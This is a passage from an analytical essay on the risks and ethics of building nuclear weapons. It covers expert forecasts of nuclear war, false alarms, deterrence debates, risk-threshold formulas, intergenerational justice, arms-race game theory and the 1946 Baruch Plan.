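*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of nuclear experts so far, conducted for the Forecasting Research Institute. Respondents estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median answer was 5 percent among 110 experts, 1 percent among 41 "superforecasters" (people with an unusually good record in forecasting contests) and 10 percent among a sample of the American public. Spread over about twenty years, these come to 0.26, 0.05 and 0.5 percent a year.

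The superforecasters have the better record in general, but they earned it on questions that resolved within a few months or years, and nobody has a record of predicting nuclear wars. Earlier experts were more pessimistic. In 2005, the median estimate among 79 security specialists was a 20 percent chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. None occurred, which counts slightly against the forecast but doesn't refute it.

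Small groups can disagree even more. In March 2022, just after Russia invaded Ukraine, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear explosion over London in the next month. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), their estimates ranged from 0.000000005 percent to 0.02 percent, a factor of four million. According to Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, another team put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war starting that year at 0.35 percent.

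The table shows the main estimates on a common scale. The last column is calculated as if the yearly chance stayed constant, which is doubtful for the reasons above.

| Estimate | Event | Chance per year | Chance in a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellman, 2008 | Full US–Russian war after a crisis like Cuba | 0.02–0.5% | 2–39% |
| Barrett and colleagues | US–Russian war after a false alarm | 0.001–7% | 0.1% to near certainty |
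| Lundgren | Any nuclear war | Over 1% | Over 65% |
| Hellman, 2020 | Full-scale nuclear war | 0.3–3% | 26–95% |
| Metaculus | Full-scale nuclear war starting in 2022 | 0.35% | 30% |
| Williams and colleagues, experts | At least 10 million deaths | 0.26% | 23% |
| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | At least 10 million deaths | 0.05% | 5% |

Nobody seems to have separately estimated $D$, the extra danger that comes from one country's decision to build the weapon, and no figure in the table can be used directly in its place. The broader estimates cover all the nuclear powers, and the experts spread the risk fairly evenly over five confrontations, including those between India and Pakistan and on the Korean peninsula. These estimates also include deliberate attacks that a rival might have made against the country even if it had been unarmed.

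### Has the accidental danger fallen?

Baum and colleagues' list gives some support to the view that the risk of accidental war has fallen. Of its 15 false alarms, 12 happened between 1960 and 1989 and only three in the next 28 years. There are good reasons to expect a decline. Bombers no longer fly around the clock with live weapons, the American and Russian arsenals are much smaller, and computers have become more reliable. In *How Dangerous?*, a historian's case against nuclear alarmism, Gavin (2020) suggests that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since 1962.

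Critics reply that we don't know about most incidents, especially recent ones. Bennett, in *Historical Case Study*, notes that governments have strong incentives to hide close calls, that top leaders may never hear of some, and that even the people who nearly caused an accident may not realise it. He therefore treats the number of known cases as a lower limit. Ten of the 15 false alarms on Baum and colleagues' list were in American warning or intelligence systems, four were Soviet or Russian, and one was French. The list has none from China, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea, though these countries have very likely had some. American documents also tend to stay secret for about 25 years, so we would expect to know of few incidents since 2000 whether or not there had been many.

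Secrecy is a better explanation for other countries' silence than for the whole decline. Many American records from the 1990s are now old enough to be released, yet the only false alarm on the list from that decade is the Norwegian rocket. By the arithmetic above, finding more harmless incidents would not raise the estimated yearly risk much, but finding one that came as close to disaster as Goldsboro would.

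Fewer false alarms also don't guarantee less risk, because one alarm during a crisis can be more dangerous than many in calm years. Barrett reports in *False Alarms, True Dangers?* that some analysts still warn of an inadvertent war between the United States and Russia despite their smaller arsenals. The Metaculus forecasters thought any nuclear escalation in 2022 would most likely start with an accident or a false alarm.

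Most of the experts in the 2024 survey worried more about conflict than about accidents. The median participant estimated that fighting between Russia and NATO would triple the risk of a nuclear catastrophe, and that an accidental nuclear explosion would not change it. The second estimate may be reasonable, since one accidental explosion would probably kill far fewer than 10 million people. But it means the median participant did not expect the explosion to start a war, or to reveal that the safeguards were worse than they had thought.

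## What a nuclear lead gained, and whether it was worth the risk

Even a risk of nuclear war as low as 0.1 percent a year is worth running only if the weapons bring something in return. The governments that built them hoped for protection against a rival with the bomb. Many also hoped having it first, or having more, would give them power over other countries. The United States had the best opportunity to test the second hope, because it was the only nuclear power from August 1945 to August 1949.

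### Four years of monopoly

Japan announced its surrender on 15 August 1945, six days after the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Nagasaki. The end of the war is the largest gain anyone can claim for the American nuclear monopoly, but the bombs were not the only cause. The Soviet Union attacked Japanese forces in Manchuria on the day of the Nagasaki bombing, and Ord thinks it is unclear whether that attack alone would have made the emperor surrender. He attributes the bombs' effect mainly to shock. A conventional raid on Tokyo in March had already killed about 100,000 people, and an atomic bomb probably still cost more than TNT with the same explosive force.

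The monopoly achieved much less against the Soviet Union. James Byrnes, by then secretary of state, went to a conference in London in September 1945 expecting the bomb to make Soviet diplomats easier to deal with. They conceded nothing important, and the conference ended without agreement. Over the next four years the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, communists took power in Czechoslovakia, and Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin. Truman sent B-29s, the type of bomber that had attacked Hiroshima, to Britain during the blockade, but the ones he sent could not carry atomic bombs. The blockade lasted another ten months, until an airlift had made it pointless. Soviet troops did leave northern Iran in 1946, and Truman later said he had sent Stalin an ultimatum, but historians have found no evidence of one.

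These results were poor partly because the United States had few bombs. According to Ord, officials thought shortly after the war that they could make 16 to 18 a year. Conventional bombing had killed about half a million Soviet civilians without forcing the country to surrender, so a few dozen atomic bombs might not have forced it to either. Soviet troops could also have occupied Western Europe in the meantime.

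The monopoly's main achievement may have been to deter a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. Winston Churchill believed that only the American bomb had prevented one. He may have been right, but the Soviet Union had just lost more than 20 million people and had other good reasons not to start another war.

The United States could also have used its advantage more ruthlessly. The philosopher Douglas Lackey notes in *Immoral Risks* (1985) that it considered preventive wars against the Soviet Union in 1948, during its nuclear monopoly, and in 1954. He says it decided against both mainly for military reasons, not moral ones.

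These years are the only direct evidence on premise 2, that it would be very bad for a rival to have the weapon first or alone. They suggest that a few years' monopoly on a small number of fission bombs gives a cautious government little power over a large and determined opponent. A Nazi monopoly could still have done great harm, because Hitler was already at war and would probably have used every bomb he had. A monopoly on a thousand hydrogen bombs would also have been far more dangerous than the American one, whoever held it. So the harm depends on who the rival is, how many weapons it can make and how long it remains the only one with them. The Joint Chiefs' word "intolerable" didn't distinguish between these cases.

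### Being ahead, and being able to hit back

Once both sides had bombs, a lead could help only less directly. Strategists often describe a nuclear crisis as a contest in taking risks: neither side wants a war, but each hopes the other will back down first. A leader who weighs gains against losses should accept a chance of war up to

$$\frac{\text{value of winning the dispute}}{\text{cost of a war}}$$

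Suppose two countries are in a dispute, and winning it is worth 6 to each. A war would cost the first country 20 and the second 60, because the first has more missiles and could destroy many of the second's before launch. The first country should then accept up to a 30 percent risk of war and the second only 10 percent, so the second should give way. But the value of winning matters as much as the cost of war. If the dispute is over the second country's own territory, which it values at 18, it should also accept a 30 percent risk, and the first country's lead no longer helps.

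The political scientist Matthew Kroenig's *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013) examined 52 pairings of nuclear-armed states in crises and found that the side with more warheads was more likely to get what it wanted. The same year, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann's *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* examined more than 200 military threats between 1918 and 2001 that demanded a change in another state's behaviour. Threats from nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than threats from other states. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that a country can't use a nuclear bomb to seize a disputed province and would face severe consequences for using one at all, so the target has little reason to believe the threat.

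The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies examined different situations. Kroenig studied crises between nuclear powers, in which the superior side was sometimes only defending what it had, while Sechser and Fuhrmann studied demands for change, many of them against countries without nuclear weapons. A lead could therefore help a country hold its position without helping it take anything new. Both studies also have a selection problem, because governments choose which crises to enter and whom to threaten. A government with many warheads may pick harder fights, or avoid the ones it expects to lose. Kroenig's data also cover only 52 pairings, several of them from the same few crises, so it is hard to separate the effect of warheads from that of armies, wealth and determination.

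Individual cases offer little evidence that nuclear superiority helped. In late 1950, China attacked American troops in Korea although it had no nuclear weapons and the United States had hundreds. Cuba in 1962 fits Kroenig's argument better, because Khrushchev withdrew his missiles when the United States had many times more warheads. But the United States also had far stronger conventional forces in the Caribbean, and Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Six of Kennedy's former advisers, including McNamara and Bundy, wrote in 1982 that nuclear superiority had not been decisive. The American lead in ICBMs also helped cause the crisis.

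A country can deter an attack even if its rival has more nuclear weapons, according to Kenneth Waltz, the best-known defender of nuclear deterrence. In *Nuclear Weapons and Intergenerational Exploitation* (2007), the political scientist Matthew Rendall summarises Waltz's argument. A government considering a conventional war can hope to win with few losses, but one that expects to lose "one city or two" has every reason to avoid a fight. Deterrence therefore requires only enough surviving weapons to do unacceptable damage, and a country that has them has little reason to race or to strike first in a crisis. Rendall concludes that on this logic, about 200 warheads each should keep the United States and Russia at least as stable as their much larger arsenals do.

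If Waltz is right, premise 3 (our building the weapon would reduce the harm) supports a modest force that can survive an attack. It gives much less support to racing to build the weapon first, and almost none to the tens of thousands of warheads the two countries later built. The main exception is a country that has no weapon and whose rival is about to get one and use it.

### Did the weapons keep the peace?

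Many defenders of nuclear weapons credit them with a much larger benefit, preventing a third world war. In *The Long Peace* (1986), the historian John Lewis Gaddis pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union had avoided fighting each other for four decades despite deep hostility and many crises. He thought nuclear weapons were one important reason, along with others such as spy satellites and a world divided between only two great powers. Waltz gave nuclear weapons more of the credit.

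John Mueller, another political scientist, thought nuclear weapons had hardly mattered. In *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), he argued that the memory of the Second World War was enough to deter the American and Soviet governments, and that each was fairly satisfied with what it had. He compared nuclear war to jumping from a fiftieth-floor window and conventional war to jumping from the fifth floor, arguing that the first is more horrifying to imagine but that people who enjoy life won't do either.

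A weakness in Mueller's comparison is that a leader may believe he will survive the fall from the fifth floor. European leaders in 1939 remembered the First World War vividly, yet some still thought they could win the next one quickly. Waltz's point is that nobody who faces retaliation with hydrogen bombs can easily believe he will survive. But Mueller needs to show only that a conventional war was unlikely, not that it was unthinkable, and by 1945 both countries had recent evidence of how terrible such a war was.

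The absence of war between the strongest powers since 1945 is mild evidence that something changed. Suppose such wars used to break out at random about once every forty years. At that rate, the chance of 81 years without one would still be about 13 percent. The length of the peace doesn't show whether the change was the bomb, American troops in Europe, or growing trade between rich countries. *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller, 2015) compared many pairs of states and found that two nuclear-armed states were not significantly less likely to fight a war than other pairs, contradicting an earlier study that had found an enormous effect. But few pairs of nuclear-armed states have existed, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

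In 1993 the political scientist John Mearsheimer urged Ukraine to keep the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory as protection against Russia. Ukraine gave them up, and Russia attacked it in 2014 and again in 2022. Ukraine never had full control of those weapons, and Russia might have used force earlier to stop it from gaining control. Even so, the case tends to support Waltz more than Mueller, because the memory of an earlier war did not restrain Russia.

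Herzog (2026), in *After Nuclear Deterrence*, reports research suggesting that the stability expected from nuclear weapons is likely to be "brittle" in crises and when technology is changing quickly. If so, a government that has seen deterrence work in calm periods, even for decades, has learned little about whether it will work in a crisis.

The long peace is also hard to use as an argument for racing. In Waltz's account, the peace depends on both sides being armed. That supports having the weapon if a rival has it, but it gives a government no reason to fear a rival getting the weapon second, or to hurry to prevent that.

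### How much added risk a builder can accept

The comparison in premise 4 needs a threshold. Let $q$ be the chance that the rival alone has the weapon, and $L$ the loss if that happens. Let $p$ be the chance of a nuclear catastrophe, and $D$ the loss from it. (These letters have different meanings from the ones in the inequality in the first section.) A 0 means that the builder holds back and a 1 that it builds. Building reduces the expected loss only if

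$$(q_0-q_1)\times L > (p_1-p_0)\times D$$

On the left is the expected harm that building averts, and on the right the expected harm it adds. Dividing both sides by $D$ gives the largest increase in the risk of catastrophe that the builder should accept:

$$p_1-p_0 < \frac{q_0-q_1}{D/L}$$

If building cuts the chance of a rival monopoly from 30 percent to 5 percent, and a catastrophe would be ten times as bad as the monopoly, the builder should accept up to 2.5 percentage points of added risk of catastrophe. If the chance of a rival monopoly started at only 10 percent, the limit falls to half a point. The table gives the limit for other values of $D/L$, with $q_1$ held at 5 percent.

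| Catastrophe compared with a rival monopoly ($D/L$) | Limit if $q_0$ = 30% | Limit if $q_0$ = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 25 points | 5 points |
| 10 times as bad | 2.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 100 times as bad | 0.25 points | 0.05 points |
| 1,000 times as bad | 0.025 points | 0.005 points |

Here, intelligence about the rival changes the answer by a factor of five, while the moral judgment of how bad the rival's victory would be compared with a catastrophe changes it by a factor of a thousand. Two people who agree on every fact about the rival can therefore still disagree about whether to build, if one thinks life under Hitler would be nearly as bad as a nuclear war and the other is comparing it with human extinction.

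These limits are stricter than they look because they cover the whole time that the weapon exists. An added risk of 2.5 percentage points over 77 years is about 0.033 percent a year. The most optimistic group in the 2024 survey of experts and forecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at about 0.05 percent a year, or 3.8 percent over 77 years. At that rate, a builder with a limit of 2.5 points passes the test only if at least a third of the risk would have existed even if it had not built the weapon. At the nuclear experts' rate, which is 18 percent over the same period, about six sevenths of the risk would have had to exist anyway. This comparison is rough because the survey asked about wars that kill at least 10 million people, which may not be ten times as bad as the monopoly in question.

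If the weapons also prevent conventional wars, that benefit belongs on the left side. Suppose another world war would kill 70 million people, a nuclear war would kill 1.4 billion, and the weapons cut the chance of a world war from 50 percent to 10 percent. The nuclear war would be 20 times as deadly, so the 40-point reduction justifies up to 2 more percentage points of nuclear risk. This addition is substantial, and it is the largest a defender of the weapons can make, but it depends on Waltz being right, and Mueller wrong, about whether the weapons prevent such wars.

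### The risk of igniting the atmosphere

In 1942, Edward Teller warned that an atomic bomb might destroy everything, and its builders had to decide what chance of that they would accept. Arthur Compton recalled that he would have preferred Nazi rule to running such a chance. If he meant any chance, however small, no benefit could have justified a test.

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview that gave Compton a less absolute view. By her account, he said the project would have stopped if the chance of ignition had been more than about three in a million. She wrote that the calculations had put it slightly lower. Hans Bethe, who did much of the checking, denied this account. He said nobody had estimated a probability, because the physics showed that the burning gas would lose energy as radiation faster than fusion could supply it, which made ignition impossible. Buck may therefore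 have misunderstood Compton, or he may have used the figure to explain to a layperson that the danger was negligible.

About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1942. Suppose a Nazi monopoly would have killed 50 million of them and the American programme cut the probability of that monopoly by 25 percentage points. Counting only people then alive, the break-even risk of ignition is about half a percent, roughly 1,800 times the limit of three in a million. Someone who accepts the lower limit must think that ending mankind is more than 80,000 times as bad as the monopoly. That is a reasonable view for anyone who counts the people who would never be born, but it implies very strict limits on the risk of a nuclear war that might also end mankind.

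A limit of three in a million is also much smaller than the chance of a mistake in the calculation. Suppose a calculation shows that a disaster is impossible, but there is a one in a thousand chance that it contains a serious error, and a one in a hundred chance of the disaster if it does. The risk is then ten in a million, over three times Compton's limit. The Castle Bravo scientists made this kind of error when they assumed that one form of lithium would add nothing to the explosion. It added more than the form they were counting on. Ord thinks the chance of a major error in the wartime calculation needed to be below 1 percent, and he is not sure that it was. He suggests that a second group of physicists should have worked on the problem independently, and another group should have looked for the best arguments against going ahead.

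If Teller had been right, stopping the American project would not have removed the danger, because a German test could also have ignited the atmosphere, so $p_0$ in the formula would have been above zero. This weakens the case for quietly giving up and strengthens the case for warning the enemy, since Hitler's physicists had as much reason as anyone to avoid igniting the atmosphere. The physics also made this risk unusually easy to settle. Once the first tests had gone off safely, nobody had to worry about it again for bombs of that kind, whereas the risk of nuclear war returns every year.

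### When nobody knows the odds

The threshold is hard to apply because nobody knows the probabilities. In the 1980s, philosophers debated this problem by asking whether the United States should keep its nuclear weapons or give them up unilaterally, when the Soviet Union already had its own. That decision differs from whether to build a first bomb, but it involves the same comparison, which Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *The Ethics of the Bomb* describes as "a lesser risk of a greater harm" against a greater risk of a lesser one.

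Lackey had argued in 1982 that deterrence failed the comparison. By his estimate, a two-sided nuclear war would kill at least fifteen times as many people as a one-sided attack on a disarmed United States. Judged by expected deaths, deterrence is better only if a one-sided attack after disarmament would be more than fifteen times as likely as a two-sided war under deterrence. If the chance of war under deterrence were 2 percent, for example, the chance of an attack after disarmament would have to exceed 30 percent. Lackey did not believe the difference was that large.

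Lackey's ratio is useful because someone who can't estimate either probability may still be confident that one is not fifteen times the other. But it counts only deaths. The philosophers Russell Hardin and Gregory Kavka, who replied to him in 1983, were unconvinced, and other critics worried that a disarmed country would be open to nuclear blackmail, which Lackey dealt with elsewhere. If the Soviet Union, with a nuclear monopoly, could have imposed its rule on other countries without firing a weapon, the loss from disarmament would have been larger than the casualties of an attack, and much more likely.

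Kavka proposed a different rule for cases where nobody has reliable probabilities but people can still tell which of two disasters is more likely. He thought they should choose the course less likely to end in disaster, even if the disaster it risks is somewhat worse. This rule tends to favour deterrence. McMahan (1986) used a contrasting principle to argue for American nuclear disarmament. Under this principle, one policy is better than another if it makes a very bad outcome less likely, even if it makes a significantly less bad outcome more likely, provided that the increase in likelihood is not significantly larger than the decrease and there are no other serious drawbacks.

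An invented case shows how these rules differ. Suppose that building cuts the chance of a rival monopoly from 30 to 5 percent but raises the chance of a nuclear catastrophe, which is ten times as bad, from 1 to 5 percent. If $L$ is the loss from a rival monopoly, the expected loss is $0.40L$ from holding back and $0.55L$ from building, so a utilitarian should hold back. Kavka's rule favours building, because the total chance of disaster falls from 31 to 10 percent if the two disasters can't both happen. McMahan's principle does not decide the case, because holding back lowers the worse risk by 4 points but raises the lesser one by 25. His principle would favour holding back only if the two changes were about the same size, which is impossible if disarmament makes domination much more likely and the chance of nuclear war was small to begin with.

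Kavka's rule is attractive when the two disasters are about equally bad, but hard to accept when one is far worse. Someone who followed it in every case would accept a 9 percent chance of extinction to avoid a 10 percent chance of losing a war. McMahan's rule is safer in that respect but leaves many cases undecided. Someone with even rough estimates would do better to put them into the formula and see whether the answer changes across the plausible range.

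The political philosopher Robert Goodin objected to trading one uncertain danger against another. Goodin (1995), *Nuclear disarmament as a moral certainty*, answers theorists who say that foreign policy offers no certainties and that people must learn to live with risk. He agrees that nobody should chase certainty where there is none, but thinks it equally foolish to give up certainty where it is available. For example, a country without nuclear weapons can suffer a nuclear attack, but it cannot fight a two-sided nuclear war. But such certainty may not last. A disarmed country can rearm, and Rendall thinks that states cannot reliably commit themselves not to do so in the middle of a conflict. A hurried race to rebuild could be more dangerous than the original arsenals.

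Some philosophers thought deterrence was wrong even if its consequences justified it, because it means threatening to kill millions of innocent people. Kavka's best-known work concerns this objection. His essay, first published in 1978 and reprinted in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, describes a country that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, because its rival would find out if it were bluffing. If the attack came anyway, retaliation would be wrong, since it would kill innocent people without a good enough reason. Most people think it is wrong to intend to do something one knows would be wrong. Kavka argues that forming the intention is right in this case, because its main effect is to prevent the attack and therefore the retaliation.

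He also concludes that a rational and good leader could not form the intention at all. Because she would know that retaliation was wrong, she could not sincerely plan to retaliate unless she became less rational or less good. He thinks leaders may rarely face this problem in practice, because bluffing usually has a reasonable chance of working.

Kavka's defence of the threat includes a comparison of risks, because he describes a case in which the balance of probable harm clearly favours having the intention. The traditional rules for a just war also require such a comparison. *Deterrence and Deontology* (1985) explains that, under one of these rules, the good an act is meant to achieve must outweigh its possible bad consequences, taking probabilities into account. People who reject utilitarianism therefore still have to estimate the risk, although they may also have other reasons to condemn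 the threat.

### Risks for people who never agreed to them

The formula adds up losses without accounting for who suffers them. A country that risked only its own citizens could argue that they gained from the weapon and had some say in the decision. But nuclear war would also kill many people in other countries. In 1985 Lackey counted five countries that practised deterrence, with about a third of the world's population. The other two thirds lived with the danger of fallout and of a "nuclear winter", in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and crops fail.

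People impose risks on others all the time, most obviously by driving. Lackey borrows a principle from the legal scholar George Fletcher, who thinks that risks are fair if people impose them on each other. Drivers do this, but a country without nuclear weapons cannot endanger a nuclear power in return, and the nuclear powers work hard to keep it that way. Lackey also compares the sizes of the two risks. At 20,000 deaths a year, drivers in the United States would take 10,000 years to kill as many people as a nuclear winter that killed 200 million abroad. By that standard, deterrence would be as safe as driving only if it failed no more than once every 10,000 years, a yearly risk of about 0.01 percent.

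A government can answer that neutral countries benefit too. A Nazi monopoly would have endangered Sweden and Brazil as well as Britain, so the first American bomb might have lowered the total risk to neutrals. That defence is plausible for 1942 but much weaker for the thousands of warheads that the United States and the Soviet Union added later, because those mainly served their rivalry while making the possible war far worse for everyone else. Lackey does not accept that the United States also did neutrals a service by refraining from preventive war, which he compares to a driver claiming credit for staying sober.

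People not yet born are in a weaker position than neutrals, because they cannot protest, threaten or vote. Rendall argues in *Nuclear Deterrence* (2021) that they would be the largest group of victims of a major nuclear war. His 2007 article accepts nearly all of the optimists' case, including the claim that deterrence makes war between great powers rare, but argues that a small risk that never shrinks will eventually produce a war. Generations before the war enjoy the peace, while later ones suffer the war's effects. He concludes that this arrangement fails under three theories of justice between generations, based on a social contract, fair distribution and the greatest total welfare.

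The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* objects that such arguments wrongly treat the years like independent coin flips. This is a good objection, and a war may well never happen if the risk shrinks fast enough. Rendall allows for this by saying that war becomes nearly certain only if the risk does not keep falling. So his argument is a reason to condemn a government that accepts the current level of risk permanently, but not one that is steadily reducing it.

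Future people also gain from peace now. Many of them will exist because their grandparents did not die in a third world war, and they will inherit cities that it would have destroyed. These gains reduce the injustice to them if nuclear weapons prevented such a war, but do not remove it if a later nuclear war would do much more damage than the war the weapons prevented.

### How the weapons became permanent

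Nuclear weapons have outlasted the Cold War rivalry. The Soviet Union lasted 42 years after its first nuclear test, and nearly 35 years after it dissolved, the United States and Russia each still have thousands of warheads. The arms-race argument usually treats building as a response to a particular rival, which suggests that the danger will end when the rivalry does. A builder who weighs the harm from that rival only against the added risk during the rivalry leaves out much of the danger, because the weapons remain afterward.

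In *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), Rendall explains this kind of lock-in, in which a technology becomes too established to give up. When the bomb was new, people disagreed about whether it threatened humanity's survival. Many leading scientists wanted international control or even world government, but Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognised the danger, governments had built their armed forces and alliances around nuclear weapons, which had become difficult and expensive to give up.

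The other part of his explanation is that nuclear weapons make major wars rarer but much worse. Voters and leaders benefit from the rarity, while the harm comes in a single catastrophe that probably won't happen during their lives. Rendall (2022) calls deterrence a "front-loaded good" for this reason. In surveys, many Americans and Russians say that nuclear war has a sizeable chance of killing them, yet few name it among their country's biggest problems. They seem to think of it as a distant danger that they can do nothing about.

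A simple calculation shows how every generation could make the same choice. Suppose that the weapons bring each generation a benefit of 3, and that there is a 2.5 percent chance of nuclear war in its lifetime, roughly what 0.1 percent a year comes to over 25 years. A war would cost that generation 100 and each of the next ten generations 50. The generation that decides expects to lose 2.5 from war and gain 3, so it keeps the weapons. Counting everyone, the expected loss is

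$$0.025 \times (100 + 10 \times 50) = 15$$

which is five times the benefit. The next generation faces the same figures and makes the same choice, and so on until the war. Nobody in this example is irrational or badly informed, and each generation would be better off if an earlier one had given up the weapons safely. Real people also care about their grandchildren, which should help. But Franziska Stärk, who compares nuclear weapons with climate change in *False Twins* (2025), argues that this injustice is especially hard to recognise. The harm has no predictable date, and public concern has stagnated.

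In *On Nuclear Embeddedness and (Ir)Reversibility* (2020), the nuclear policy specialist William Walker argues that the decision to build nuclear weapons becomes much harder to reverse once a country moves from developing them to deploying them. The country builds factories and bases, writes the weapons into its war plans, and comes to think of itself as a nuclear power. Officials who doubt the value of deterrence risk losing their influence over nuclear policy. Other governments eventually accept the arsenal and stop pressing the country to give it up.

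Smaller arsenals are an alternative to full disarmament. Rendall would prefer abolition, but he recommends that the United States and Russia cut their arsenals to a few hundred warheads because rearmament in a crisis would be dangerous. The cuts would mainly reduce $D$, the loss if deterrence fails. If a war with small arsenals did a tenth of the damage, a government could accept ten times the added risk for the same benefit. On Waltz's view of deterrence, the cuts would also reduce protection very little.

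Several countries have abandoned nuclear programmes before finishing them, but Walker finds that no fully established nuclear power has given up its weapons or come close to doing so. South Africa, the nearest to an exception, had built seven warheads when it dismantled its programme, but had not yet made them into usable weapons or organised its armed forces around them.

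## Could the rivals have stopped? Agreements, restraint and readiness

No established nuclear power has ever given up its weapons, so the easiest time to avoid an arms race is before a country has built much. Premise 5 of the arms-race argument is that even then, no alternative is better than building. A country could instead reach an agreement with its rival, hold back without one, or prepare to build without actually building. Whether these alternatives can work depends partly on what the rival wants.

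### Two games that look alike

Suppose that countries A and B each decide whether to arm. The tables below use invented numbers, with A's number first and higher numbers meaning better outcomes. The first table is a prisoner's dilemma.

| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A arms** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by arming, whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B arms. The same is true for B, so both arm and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back.

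The second table shows a stag hunt, a game named after Rousseau's story of hunters who must work together to catch a deer but can each catch a hare alone.

| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A arms** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The only change is that each country now likes a world without the weapon better than having it alone. A government that wants only to be safe might feel this way, since nobody can steal or accidentally set off a weapon that doesn't exist. A now wants to do whatever B does. If $x$ is the chance that B will hold back, A should hold back too when

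$$4x > 3x + (1-x)$$

which means when $x$ is above one half. Two governments that both want a world without the weapon can therefore still end up armed, because neither is sure enough of the other.

In a stag hunt, good information about the rival may be all the two countries need. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would still like to cheat, so an agreement has to make cheating unprofitable. Suppose inspectors catch a cheating country with probability $d$ before its weapons are ready, and the other country then arms too, leaving each with a payoff of 1. Cheating is worth $4(1-d)+d$ on average, which is less than the 3 from keeping the agreement if $d$ is above a third. A more useful weapon requires better inspections. If having it alone were worth 10 instead of 4, inspectors would have to catch more than 78 percent of cheats.

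Two governments may both arm in either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, so historians can't tell which game they were playing just from the fact that both armed. Often the governments don't know themselves. Sakharov thought Stalin would have exploited American restraint, which implies that Stalin had the preferences of a prisoner's dilemma. A country that faces such a rival without reliable inspections should arm, even if its own preferences are those of a stag hunt.

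### Arming that helps and arming that doesn't

The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in 1950. He argued that even states that want only safety end up competing for power, because none can be certain what the others intend. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Robert Jervis explained that the dilemma is less severe when defending is easier than attacking and when each state can tell whether the others' weapons are meant for defence.

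Nuclear weapons reverse some of the usual labels of "offensive" and "defensive". In Jervis's terms, a missile on a hidden submarine is defensive if it can destroy a city but not a missile silo, because it is little threat to a country that doesn't attack first. A missile shield can help an attacker, because a country that has one might strike first and hope the shield will stop the few missiles its rival has left.

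In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* (2004), Charles Glaser asked instead whether arming was the best policy available to the state that did it. Sometimes it is, even if the rival arms in response, because the danger is real and holding back would be worse. At other times arming leaves the state less safe than another policy would have, perhaps because its leaders misread the rival or gave in to an armed service that wanted the weapons. Glaser blames the arms race itself for the danger only when arming was a mistake. His test amounts to applying premise 5 to each weapon separately, which is fairer than approving or condemning a whole arms race.

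### Do arms races lead to war?

Michael Wallace published the best-known statistics in 1979. He studied 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965. Of the 28 in which the two countries were in an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with three of the other 71.

That difference is very large, but critics soon found reasons to doubt it. Wallace counted each world war many times, once for each pair of countries that fought in it. His measure could also count rapid arming by only one side as an arms race. Paul Diehl corrected for these problems in 1983 and found that only a quarter of disputes with build-ups on both sides became wars, and that more than three quarters of the wars started without such a mutual build-up.

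Susan Sample tried to settle the disagreement in a series of studies from 1997 onwards, using disputes between 1816 and 1993. She found that build-ups on both sides made war more likely, but that the link disappeared after 1945. In 2005, Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison pointed out another weakness, which is that a study that starts from disputes can't detect an arms race that prevented one. They looked at pairs of rival states instead, and found that arms races were still followed by more disputes and more wars.

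None of this shows that arms races cause wars, because countries that expect a war tend to arm for it. Suppose racing has no effect on the chance of war. Of 100 hostile pairs of countries, 80 race, and every pair has a 50 percent chance of war whether it races or not. Of 100 friendlier pairs, 10 race, and every pair has a 2 percent chance. About 45 percent of the pairs that race would then go to war, compared with 11 percent of the rest. A researcher who could not measure hostility would conclude that racing made war four times as likely.

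Researchers try to allow for this by comparing rivals with other rivals, as Gibler and his colleagues did, but some rivals are more hostile than others. Nearly all the wars in these samples were between countries without nuclear weapons. The statistics are a reason to doubt that arms races usually keep the peace, but they are weak evidence on whether the American and Soviet build-ups made war more likely.

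### The Baruch Plan

The most ambitious attempt to prevent the nuclear arms race came in 1946. That March, a group working under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority should own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, starting with the uranium mines. They thought inspectors could not reliably detect cheating if each government ran its own plants. If the authority alone could run such plants, any national plant would be proof of cheating. The authority would also spread its plants among countries, so if a government seized the ones on its soil, the seizure would warn everyone and its rivals would still have plants on theirs.

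Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the plan to the United Nations in June. He added swift punishment for violators, with no country able to veto it. The United States would give up its bombs only when the system was working. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, for the Soviet Union, proposed that countries first ban the weapons and destroy existing ones, then work out controls. Each government was asking the other to take the first risk, the position that scores 0 in both tables. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet agreement.

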